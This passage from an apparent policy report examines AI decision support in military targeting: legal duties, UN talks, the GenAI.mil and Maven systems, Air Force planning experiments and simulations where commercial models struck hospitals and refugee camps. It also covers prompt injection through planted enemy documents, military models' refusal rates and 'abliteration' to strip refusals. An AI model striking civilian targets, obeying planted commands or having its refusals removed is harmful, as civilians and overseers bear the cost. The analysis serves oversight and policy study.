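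Even if Omand is right about what machines can do, the commander still carries the duty. If a program weighed civilian harm better than most officers, a commander would have good reason to consult it, but would still have to decide how far to trust it for a particular attack and answer for that choice. Omand's argument is strongest for defence against fast missiles, where a person has no time to weigh anything. It is weaker for a headquarters that prepares 200 target files a day, because the people there have more time.

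#### What this means for a tool that only advises

The checker's report can help an officer verify a target, but it isn't enough on its own, because recent evidence may still not show that the target is a military objective.

A good checker could also raise the legal standard its users must meet. Article 57 requires everything "feasible", and once a headquarters has a quick way to find outdated evidence, it becomes harder to defend skipping that step, and harder still to defend ignoring a warning. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) recounts an allegation that a US strike on a school during the Iran war relied on outdated data. An algorithm reportedly identified the target, and the people overseeing it missed the error. If that account is correct, checking the age of the evidence was one of the most important precautions to take.

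The duty to stop an attack affects who should receive warnings. Suppose a reviewer learns on Tuesday that a file approved on Monday relies on an old image. A note in the file is useless if the aircraft has already taken off, so the headquarters needs a way to reach someone who can call off the strike. The staff who estimate civilian harm should also receive the warning, because they may have used the same image to count the people near the target.

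#### Reviewing new weapons

Article 36 of the protocol requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. States disagree about whether customary law requires the same of countries outside the protocol, but the Pentagon conducts legal reviews of weapons under its own policy.

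It is unclear how far Article 36 covers decision support. The checker is probably not a weapon, means or method of warfare, because it only reports on the age of evidence and holds files. A program that nominates targets is more likely to count as part of a method of warfare, because it influences what the force attacks. The safest course is to have a lawyer decide the question early and record the reasons. British teams must already do something similar, because JSP 936 requires legal advice at the start of every AI project. If the tool's role changes, the lawyer should reconsider the question.

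### The UN talks of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Before their review conference in Geneva on 16–21 November, an expert group had agreed on the elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it would be binding (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

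The conference did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Diplomats said in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) that Russian procedural objections had caused some formal sessions to be cancelled. Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would have accepted a binding protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), even though its forces use drones that find and strike targets by computer vision.

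The parties agreed on a two-year mandate for the experts to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). Some observers want governments to prepare a separate process in which no single country has a veto.

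New treaty rules from these talks are therefore unlikely before 2028, and existing law continues to apply. The talks concern weapons, so even a binding protocol might not cover the checker. But a force buying an autonomous weapon now should expect the rules to change during the weapon's service life and make sure it can tighten the weapon's limits later.

### Three standards for human control

In September 2025, 42 states used the phrase "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to the UN expert group. Britain also uses the phrase, but says it achieves such control through "context-appropriate human involvement", which is close to the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". The UN expert group has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines elements of the British and American wording.

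Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command" instead. They argue that control assumes a fairly simple machine that a person manages step by step. As machines act more independently, the person's role becomes more like a commander's: stating the purpose, setting the constraints and acceptable risk, and monitoring progress. This approach would suit a unit that has lost contact with its drones. It also relies on mission command, and they concede that several principles of mission command apply to machines only in some contexts.

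None of the three standards has an agreed test, but a proposed change to the checker shows roughly how they differ. Only a reviewer can now release a held file. Suppose the supplier offers to let the checker release a file itself when a newer image appears to confirm the target. One day the checker holds 20 files, and newer images arrive for 12 of them. The table gives a plausible reading of each standard.

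| Standard | May the checker flag and hold files? | May it release the 12 files? | May it declare a target valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Yes | No; a reviewer compares the images and releases each file | No |
| Appropriate human judgment | Yes | Perhaps some; if 3 of the targets are near homes, a reviewer handles those and the checker releases 9 | No, because validation includes a legal judgement |
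| Meaningful human command | Yes | Yes, under a written rule from the commander, while reviewers monitor and can recall a file | Doubtful, even with criteria set in advance |

The last answer is the most open to dispute. A commander could argue that the criteria contain the legal judgement and that the checker only applies them. That argument might hold for a target such as a warship at sea, which is comparatively easy to describe in advance. It is weak for a warehouse that has become a clinic but may still hold ammunition, because someone has to weigh facts that nobody listed beforehand.

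For the 12 files, the strictest standard requires a reviewer to make 12 comparisons a day, which is little work to ensure that a person sees each new image before the file moves on. If 12 files arrived every minute, no reviewer could keep up, and the headquarters would have to choose between a slower process and a looser standard.

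## Choose between a general-purpose assistant and a role-bound system

A headquarters could do the target-file checker's job in three ways. Reviewers could paste each file into a general-purpose assistant. The headquarters could build a program that only compares a file with recent images and records. Or it could put a commercial language model inside software that controls what the model sees and the form of its answer.

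The US armed forces use all three arrangements. A general-purpose assistant suits most office work, where users can check an answer before it does any harm. A system that informs decisions to use force needs a fixed task, although it can often run on a general-purpose model.

### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, available to more than 3 million military members, civilian employees and contractors. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok were added on 31 August 2026. A contract dispute with Anthropic kept its model, Claude, off the portal. The portal is approved for sensitive unclassified data, so an officer may upload a draft supply plan but not a secret target file.

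Users can chat, upload files, keep long-running projects and build custom chatbots for repeated tasks, such as filling in travel forms. The Pentagon recommends ChatGPT for planning, policy, logistics and administration, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that early users praised the GenAI.mil portal for memos, slides and award packages, but some doubted that it could do much more.

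Adoption was fast. In June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that 1.5 million people were using AI every day, up from 80,000 in December (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). They probably weren't all using it daily, because two weeks later the Pentagon's digital and AI office counted 1.6 million people who had ever used the portal (CDAO, 2026). By September an official claimed more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026).

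These counts are good evidence that people want the tool, but they don't establish whether its work is any good, which Rogelberg (2026) treats as an open question. Michael's best example was an annual report to Congress that would take 200 hours of staff time and now takes five. He gave no figure for errors in the draft.

Michael compared the portal's rules to those for a web browser, which staff can also use to look for things the department forbids. The comparison works for misconduct but less well for honest mistakes, because a chatbot may invent part of its answer. Michael also said he meant the average employee, not fighters in Central Command, but either can put questions to a general-purpose assistant. About 50,000 people had signed up for training by then, or one for every 30 users.

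### Systems built for one task

When the Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, its only task at first was to find potential targets in drone video. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than analysts could watch, so the project used computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. Current versions put a yellow box around each possible target in drone or satellite video, and analysts check the labels, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

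A detector like this cannot draft a memo or give a legal opinion. Testers can run it on images whose contents they already know, then count what it finds and misses.

Single-task tools can be hard to keep separate, though. In June 2026, CDAO announced that it was moving the search functions and data of GAMECHANGER, a tool for searching Pentagon policy documents, to GenAI.mil, starting with Gemini. One portal is easier to find than two, and a chatbot handles vague questions better. But a chatbot may paraphrase a policy instead of leading the user to the text as a search tool does, so an officer who needs to know exactly what an order permits should still open the document.

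### Claude inside Maven

Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that grew out of the project, puts a general-purpose model inside targeting software. The platform gathers data onto one map, and at Central Command in 2024 it drew on 179 sources. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user selects a target that computer vision has detected and compares the available aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects on the same screen.

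Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks. CSIS reports that language models appear to let analysts query data in plain English and find patterns across thousands of detections. They can also help develop courses of action.

The workflow is specific to targeting, but the model's task is only partly fixed. Palantir's documentation describes a tool for "ad hoc analyses" of files that users upload, and another for building new functions without writing code. Anyone using those tools has something close to a general-purpose assistant that is connected to secret data and a targeting screen.

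#### What the numbers from Iran count

The system's best-known use is in Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), the White House later gave a total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, which is about 340 a day.

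None of these counts separates targets that AI proposed from targets that people found. The Washington Post came closest. Two of its sources said that Maven with Claude suggested hundreds of targets during planning, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran*. Kane and Chaudhry cite the Post as saying that Central Command used the system to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets. It is safer to say that the system suggested hundreds of targets and that US forces struck 1,000.

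Officials describe Maven's role differently. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that the campaign "leveraged" Maven to strike 13,000 targets. "Leveraged" could mean anything from choosing a target to plotting it on a map. Michael said that a specialist group develops target lists "independent of AI" and that AI can then help decide when to strike. His account and the Post's could both be true if he meant the final lists and the Post's sources meant suggestions, but nobody has published enough to confirm this.

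It is also unclear which model did what. CSIS writes that Anthropic had powered Maven's language features up to that point. Yet Stanley stated under oath in June that Grok had helped US forces deliver 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets within 96 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*. If he meant the opening days, that would be most of the campaign so far. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* explains that the government submitted his statement to defend the gas turbines that power an xAI data centre. The government therefore had a reason to stress Grok's importance.

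The evidence for speed is better. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. But the exercises don't show how many targets would have been wrong in a war. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the strike on the school in Minab. Central Command's preliminary assessment pointed to maps that still showed the site as military, an error that faster software would only have passed to the commander sooner.

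#### A role that keeps growing

Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Maven's uses now include supply chains, force readiness and budget data (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that it has replaced six to ten older systems.

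The language-model part of Maven seems to have grown fastest. During the Iran campaign, classified use of Maven rose 89 percent in a month, while peak daily use of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, rose about 45-fold. A system that began with one task can therefore become a general-purpose assistant without anyone deciding that it should. To prevent that, each new use needs its own approval.

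### The case for a wide scope

Nobody knows in advance everything a language model will be useful for, and a general-purpose assistant lets staff find out. Within about six months of GenAI.mil's launch, staff had used it to build more than 100,000 customised agents. An approval team spending one working day on each would have needed about 400 years. According to Michael, the Pentagon deliberately gives people the tool, studies what they do with it and spreads the uses that work.

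In *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, a commentary from the US Army War College, Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) compare the use of generative AI to the early use of tanks and aircraft. Armies first assigned tanks to the infantry, so the tanks advanced at walking pace. Commanders who doubted that aircraft could attack kept them on reconnaissance. A headquarters that confines a language model to summarising reports may be wasting it in the same way.

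Enthusiasts also oversold the tank and the bomber. Basil Liddell Hart and J. F. C. Fuller thought the tank would make infantry largely obsolete, and Giulio Douhet argued that bombers could force a surrender without costly ground battles. Armies found better uses for both by experimenting and then writing doctrine. This history supports giving an AI system wide scope in exercises, where a bad answer only wastes time, more than it supports doing so in operations.

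The War College ran such an experiment in May 2025, using a generative AI system called Donovan in a weeklong war game. Donovan could not calculate on its own, so it guessed movement times from its database, and it could not reason about geography. Connecting a model to a route calculator should correct the movement times. The planners discovered the problem in a game, before any real convoy depended on the answer.

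General models can also be cheaper, because the supplier spreads its expenses over millions of civilian customers. Wilcox and Pfaff accept that a civilian product is often good enough to be the most economical choice, although it gives the Army the same models that high-school pupils use for their essays. The saving also depends on how long staff spend checking the output. They would still save 155 hours if the report to Congress took five hours to draft and another 40 to check. But a chatbot that assessed a target file in a minute would save no time if a reviewer still needed the usual two hours to verify the assessment.

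Wilcox and Pfaff's abstract is a good example of work for a general-purpose assistant. Gemini wrote it on GenAI.mil, and an author edited it lightly. The authors knew what their article said, so they could spot a mistake at once.

### The case for a narrow scope

A role-bound system is easier to test because the testers know what it is for. To test an assistant that takes any question, they would have to guess what people will ask.

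*Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) illustrates how unevenly models perform across tasks with an example from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A human colleague who can do a hard job can usually do an easier one, but a staff officer who assumes the same of a chatbot may be wrong.

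Even a role-bound system needs new tests when its model changes, and that may happen often. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt advanced models within 30 days of their release.

Narrow scope also limits what an attacker can achieve. Language models sometimes treat text they read as an instruction, so an enemy could hide a command in a document that US forces are likely to capture. An assistant connected to email and staff files might obey and send those files out. The checker has no email account. A hidden command could still make it report an outdated file as current, which is dangerous, but its testers know to look for that error. Solomon's *Regulating LLMs in Warfare* argues that language models need explicit decision rights, testing and traceable approvals, partly because staff can easily move them from one mission to another.

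Responsibility is also clearer with a role-bound system. If the checker misses an outdated file, investigators can find out who approved its role, whether the tests were adequate and whether the reviewer followed the procedure. If an officer instead copies a general-purpose chatbot's answer into the file, the officer is responsible for relying on it, but the supplier, the portal's managers and the commander can all truthfully say they never approved that use.

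#### How narrow is narrow enough?

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that flexible systems without well-defined uses or guardrails can confuse operators and lead to misuse. It advises commanders to set the time, place and context in which staff may use a decision-support system, and to adjust these limits as conditions change, but it does not insist on one task per system. Operators involved in lethal operations should pass an examination for their role, and units should renew their certification regularly.

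CSET also distinguishes predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about people. "When will this convoy reach the bridge?" and "What will the enemy commander do next?" are equally narrow questions. A system might become reliable at answering the first, but the second involves uncertainty that remains however narrowly the question is framed.

A narrow tool can have other serious faults. Wood and colleagues discuss Clearview AI, whose system does only face recognition. The company says the system uses 10 billion images, which it gathered from the internet. It is uncertain whether gathering them was legal, and the system's overall reliability is unclear. Wood and colleagues recommend judging systems one by one, which also means looking at the context and limits of use. They say these usually matter more than the system itself.

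#### Keeping commercial models out of targeting

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) objects to foundation models themselves as a basis for military AI. These are large general models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that developers adapt to many uses. The paper argues that nobody can reliably prevent the personal information in commercial models from contributing to surveillance and targeting, and that adversaries can use widely available models for the same purpose. Putting such models into military systems also gives attackers new ways to compromise those systems. The paper concludes that it may be necessary to insulate military AI and personal data from commercial foundation models.

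A well-defined role answers only part of this objection. If someone has tampered with a model's training data, a checker built on it will have the same flaw, however narrow its task. Running the model on a classified network makes it harder for secrets to leak out, but doesn't change what the model has already learned. But a force that trained its own models from scratch would pay far more, and they would probably lag behind commercial ones. The objection is strongest for systems that help identify people, because errors and leaked personal data can do the most harm there. It is weaker for a tool that checks the date of a warehouse photograph.

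### General and military-tuned models

Suppliers can also train a general model further on military material. One reason is that commercial models sometimes refuse legitimate military questions because their developers trained them to avoid helping with violence.

The size of that problem depends heavily on the questions. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 20 models on more than 500 questions about topics such as rules of engagement and the treatment of detainees. No model refused more than 1.7 percent of them. Accuracy ranged from 81 to 95 percent, and several older general models scored near the top. Newer models may do better, but one wrong answer in 20 would be a poor record for anyone advising on whether a strike is legal.

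*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) covers 31 public models and 3 military ones, and reports an outright refusal rate as high as 98.2 percent. Its main test uses questions from veterans of the US Army and special forces. These were questions that models seemed likely to refuse, so a headquarters should expect a lower rate. How much lower depends on its work.

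Military tuning alone did not eliminate refusals. The same paper describes removing them from a military-tuned version of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and modify. The method, called abliteration, suppresses the internal pattern that leads a model to refuse. It raised the share of questions the model answered by 66.5 percentage points, so the tuned model had answered at most about a third of them before. Its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2 percent.

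The paper ends by calling for more specialised military models, which would benefit any company that sells them. Before relying on these figures, a buyer should find out whether the authors work for such a company and repeat the test with questions from the buyer's own staff.

Removing refusals also has a drawback that these scores don't measure. A model that never refuses will help with an unlawful request as readily as a lawful one, so the limits have to come from the role, the software around the model and the people using it. For some roles, refusals are easy to manage. If the checker's model refused 1.7 percent of 200 files a day, about three would go unanswered each day. The software should hold those files for a person, because it would be dangerous to treat "no answer" as "no problem found".

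### Matching the design to the task

A headquarters can use different designs for different tasks. If it lists 50 tasks that AI might help with, and defining and testing a role for each takes two weeks, doing all 50 in turn would take almost two years. If only six of them could affect whom or what the force attacks, the staff could define and test roles for those six in 12 weeks. Meanwhile, they could use a general-purpose assistant for the other 44, under ordinary rules about secrecy and checking.

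The target-file checker is one of the six, and the best version would probably use a general model for part of the job. Comparing two dates needs no AI, so ordinary code should do it. Computer vision can look for changes between images. A language model is useful for reading reports written in different styles and languages, such as a local news item about a clinic opening in an old warehouse. The software would choose the documents and accept only three answers from the model: current, outdated or unable to tell. Reviewers would not be able to type in their own questions, such as whether a target is valid.

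Nichols proposes a way for systems to take on more work over time. He wants the Pentagon to organise agents under commanders, qualify them on real mission tasks and run them on models that units control, with humans responsible for the risk. His practical experience comes from a hobby, running dozens of agents in his basement to find underpriced computer hardware. A bad purchase costs him some money, so this experience is weak evidence about how agents would behave in combat.

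His idea of qualification is still useful. An agent could be capable of many tasks but have permission only for those on which it has passed a test. If reviewers wanted the checker to explain why two reports conflict, they could try that in an exercise, test it and then add it to the role. It would help if the unit controlled the model, because a supplier could not then replace it without the unit's agreement.

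| Condition | Design it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Staff are still discovering what AI can do for them, in office work or exercises | General-purpose assistant | Nobody can yet write a sensible role |
| The user can check the answer quickly, and a mistake does little harm | General-purpose assistant | Formal testing would cost more than the errors |
| Requests vary and rarely recur | General-purpose assistant | There is no stable task to test |
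| The output could affect whom or what the force attacks | Role-bound system | Users need test results for that exact task |
| The same task comes up hundreds of times a day | Role-bound system | One round of testing serves many cases, and people are unlikely to check each one fully |
| The system reads captured documents or other text that an enemy could plant | Role-bound system with few connections | A hidden command can do less damage |
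| The task is fixed, but the material is free text in many styles or languages | Role-bound system with a general model inside | The model handles the variety while the software limits its task |
| The supplier can change the model without notice | Role-bound system on a model the force controls | Test results stay valid until the force decides to change the model |

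## Choose the role

A headquarters that has decided to build a role-bound system must still choose which part of the job the system will do. "Planning" and "targeting" are too broad, because each covers many tasks.

### Where automation tends to work

Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* offers a way to tell the promising tasks from the others. He treats modern AI as a form of prediction, which means using the information you have to fill in the information you lack. Forecasting rain, translating a sentence and labelling a photograph are all prediction in this sense. A decision also needs good data and a judgement about which outcomes matter. A weather program can estimate the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet.

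Full automation may be feasible when people can write the decision in advance as "if X, then Y" and have plenty of data for recognising X. A ride-sharing company can automate routing and billing because it has standard maps and records of many earlier trips, but it still needs a driver's judgement in a crowded street.

War tends to make data less reliable and judgement harder, because enemies hide and deceive, and commanders, allies and politicians disagree about aims. But a lot of military work takes place away from the fighting and follows fixed procedures. Lindsay expects automation to do best in this work, in fields such as logistics, personnel, medicine and intelligence analysis, although he thinks people will still have to keep intervening.

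He takes a warning from the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to shoot down ballistic missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from its computing panel because he thought nobody could write proper requirements for the software. Programmers would have to assume what enemy missiles and decoys looked like, and the enemy could change them on the day of battle. Programmers had fixed other military software in the field, but a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that. A written role has the same weakness if it depends on facts that the enemy controls.

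Lindsay also considers eight conditions for automating a task with machine learning, taken from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. He thinks war makes all of them harder to meet except tolerance for error, which varies with the mission. The table applies the conditions to the target-file checker.

| Condition | The difficulty in war | The target-file checker |
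|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs are well defined | Hundreds of factors interact | Meets it: one file goes in and one of three answers comes out |
| Many past examples exist | Every war has unique features | Partly meets it: 8 outdated files a day would give 240 examples in 30 days, if someone found them all |
| Goals and feedback are clear | People dispute the aims, which also change | Mostly meets it: analysts can often establish later whether the evidence was current |
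| The task needs no long reasoning from background knowledge | Commanders rely on such reasoning | Partly meets it: comparing dates needs none, but recognising a new clinic does |
| Nobody needs a detailed explanation | Commanders expect reasons | Fails it, so each report must name the images and records behind it |
| Users can tolerate errors | Tolerance is very low in a hostage rescue or a nuclear operation | Users can tolerate a few needless holds, but very few missed files |
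| The task changes slowly | Each side adapts to the other | Partly meets it: an enemy may learn to disguise changes to a site |
| The task needs no physical skill | Even staff officers travel to inspect and fix problems | Meets it |

Lindsay wrote when ChatGPT was new. Language models have since become much better at long reasoning, so the fourth condition probably rules out fewer tasks now. Better models do less to make up for missing data, because no model can establish what is now on a site that nobody has photographed for a month.

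### Summarising and sorting intelligence

Lindsay lists intelligence analysis as a promising field, and much of it resembles civilian office work. Sorting reports fits his argument well because analysts can agree in advance on labels for place, unit, subject and urgency, then check the software's labels against their own.

Summarising is harder because it requires deciding what to leave out, and the right choice depends on who will read the summary. A logistics officer wants to know whether a bridge is open, while a targeting officer needs to know that families have moved into the building beside it. Suppose 500 reports arrive overnight and 10 of them mention civilians returning to a district. A two-page summary with room for about 30 reports could omit all 10, even if every sentence in it were accurate.

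The role should therefore specify the reader and the question the summary is meant to answer. It can also list subjects that the software must never leave out, such as civilians near a proposed target. Ordinary code could attach every report labeled with one of those subjects to the summary, so the reader doesn't depend on the model to select them.

The role should also specify the period the summary covers. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, report that in experiments at the US Army War College, language models did not reliably remember anything beyond their context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Last night's reports may fit in that window even if a month's don't. Newer models have larger windows, but a headquarters should still measure what the summaries leave out. Lindsay bases his case for intelligence work on how the work is organised and gives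 no error rates. Analysts could read 50 omitted reports each week and count how many belonged in the summary.

### Developing courses of action

The US Air Force has tested AI on planning in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The Air Force claimed that tools in the first 2025 experiment made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

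The second experiment, DASH-2, took place in Las Vegas that summer. Six company teams and one Air Force team had two weeks to build tools with a single function, which was to choose the best available weapon for a target that someone had already identified. Human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, about 400 times as many per minute.

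Some of those plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, who was on the team running the experiments, called the errors subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes his example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. A planner in a hurry could easily miss that, because the weapon, the aircraft and the target might all look right.

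The Air Force's own account is more favourable. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley writes that the software was about as accurate as people. Both accounts can be true if the human plans also contained errors. Henley adds that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

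These tools can produce options faster than the staff can check them. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems within an hour, or some 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, 90 of the 300 would be unusable, and an officer who spent a minute on each of the 300 would need five hours to check them all. The role should limit such a tool to a few options and require it to list the weather, fuel and other assumptions behind each one.

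#### What the 97 percent means

In DASH-3, held in September 2025, planners from the United States, Canada and Britain faced harder problems, such as protecting a drifting warship or moving aircraft from a damaged base. The AI tools took less than a minute to generate a course of action, while people took around 19 minutes. *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, published by DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the human plans. The organisers saw no hallucinations, or made-up outputs.

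This compares the best of several tools with human planners in general. A buyer would also want to see results for the average tool and the best human team. The Air Force evaluated the plans, but the published accounts don't name the judges or explain how they decided whether a plan was viable. If the judges knew which plans came from machines, it could have influenced their decisions.

The conditions were also hard on the human planners. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put the planners under time pressure. Most of the planners had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. They had an hour, about 20 pages of background reading and unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. Unlike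 the best tools, they forgot or misremembered parts of the reading when time was short.

The machine coped better with novelty than the people did, which seems to contradict Lindsay, but it worked in conditions close to the orderly setting in which Lindsay expects automation to succeed. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The briefing also included each weapon's chance of success against a given target. A wartime staff would have to do the same preparation with data that was late, contradictory or false. The simulation also did not fully include weather, which had caused problems for the tools in DASH-2. Human organisers announced closed airfields and delays by hand.

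Colonel John Ohlund, who led the effort, said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational planning staffs. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing an executable plan, so even a tool with a perfect score would do only part of the job. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

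Later experiments have not yet established how good the plans are. The Air Force held a larger one in May 2026, and *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) reports that early analysis again pointed to faster decisions. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes another, in which a Space Force officer led a mixed crew. The article covers workload and ways of buying software quickly but does not report what share of the plans were viable.

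#### A flawed first draft

Evaluators scored the plans in DASH, but staff officers in a real headquarters also have to notice when a plan is bad. Wilcox and Metcalf saw a team struggle with this on 18 July 2025, when officers on an Army War College course played a game about the Pacific with Donovan, a system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The college had tried the same system in its May war game. The instructors had discouraged the team from using Donovan at the outset, but the team asked it for a solution as soon as the rules allowed.

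Donovan's plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players built on it for half an hour before they noticed. Even then, one of them deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay. Wilcox and Metcalf blame automation bias and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first proposal one sees.

They call this evidence anecdotal, and no second team played the same game without AI. Human planners also anchor on a colleague's first draft. But a role can reduce the danger with little effort. It can make the tool available only after the staff have written their own outline, and require every plan to list how much fuel, ammunition and transport it would use. The team in the Pacific game might then have seen the shortage in the first minute.

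### Proposing targets

A program that proposes targets needs data about what is where, but someone must also settle what counts as a military objective, how much civilian harm is acceptable, and what the commander wants to achieve. Lawyers and commanders can disagree about all of these in a particular case.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested what language models choose when nobody has settled these matters for them. He used three commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. In each simulation, one model played six invented nations in an air conflict over 14 turns. He ran 90 simulations, 30 per model, with the crisis set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

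On each turn, a nation could choose three actions from a menu of 30, ranging from diplomacy to air strikes. Fifteen of the actions were strikes, five each on military, civilian and dual-use targets. The civilian targets included a hospital and a refugee camp. Dual-use targets, such as a bridge or a power station, serve both soldiers and civilians, and whether striking them is lawful depends on the circumstances.

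Drinkall measured legal risk by the average number of strikes per simulation on civilian targets and, separately, on dual-use targets. He also assigned each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on the average of three past attacks. A strike on a bridge counted as 5 deaths and one on a hospital as 210. He used these values to measure moral risk in two ways, as the average expected deaths per strike and as the average expected deaths from the worst strike in each simulation.

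| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Civilian-target strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Llama's strikes on civilian and dual-use targets also had the highest expected death toll, averaging 28.4 per strike, compared with 17.6 for Gemini. Llama clearly struck civilian targets more often than Gemini, but GPT-4o's count was not statistically distinguishable from either. Region made little difference to civilian strikes. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model amounts to choosing a level of legal and moral risk. That is a good reason to name the model and its version in the written role.

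Six nations taking three actions per turn for 14 turns could take at most 252 actions in a simulation, so Llama's 3.47 civilian strikes were at least 1.4 percent of its actions. At that rate, 200 proposals a day would include about three strikes on civilian targets. A real staff should not expect this exact figure, because the set-up probably affected the results a great deal. Drinkall notes that strikes made up half the menu, which may have encouraged aggression. He also had no human players for comparison, and suppliers have since released newer models.

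The simulations also differed greatly from the way a military staff works. The models acted as governments and could choose "refugee camp" from a menu of targets, an option no competent staff would offer a planner. They had no intelligence files, legal adviser, no-strike list or commander who could refuse. The study is therefore a poor forecast of wartime errors, but it is useful for seeing what the models do without these safeguards.

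A role can also take that option away from the software. The program could be limited to ranking targets that the board has already validated, with ordinary code removing anything on the no-strike list before it reaches the model. Setting priorities among approved targets is a narrower task than finding new ones. The program would still inherit any mistake in the list, for example if old maps recorded a school as part of a naval base.

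### Advising on escalation

In a crisis, a leader may ask whether a threat or a limited strike would make an enemy back down or hit back harder. Lindsay's argument gives the least reason to hope that AI can help with this question. No two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war, so nobody has data on how one unfolds, and the judgement involved is among the most disputed in politics.

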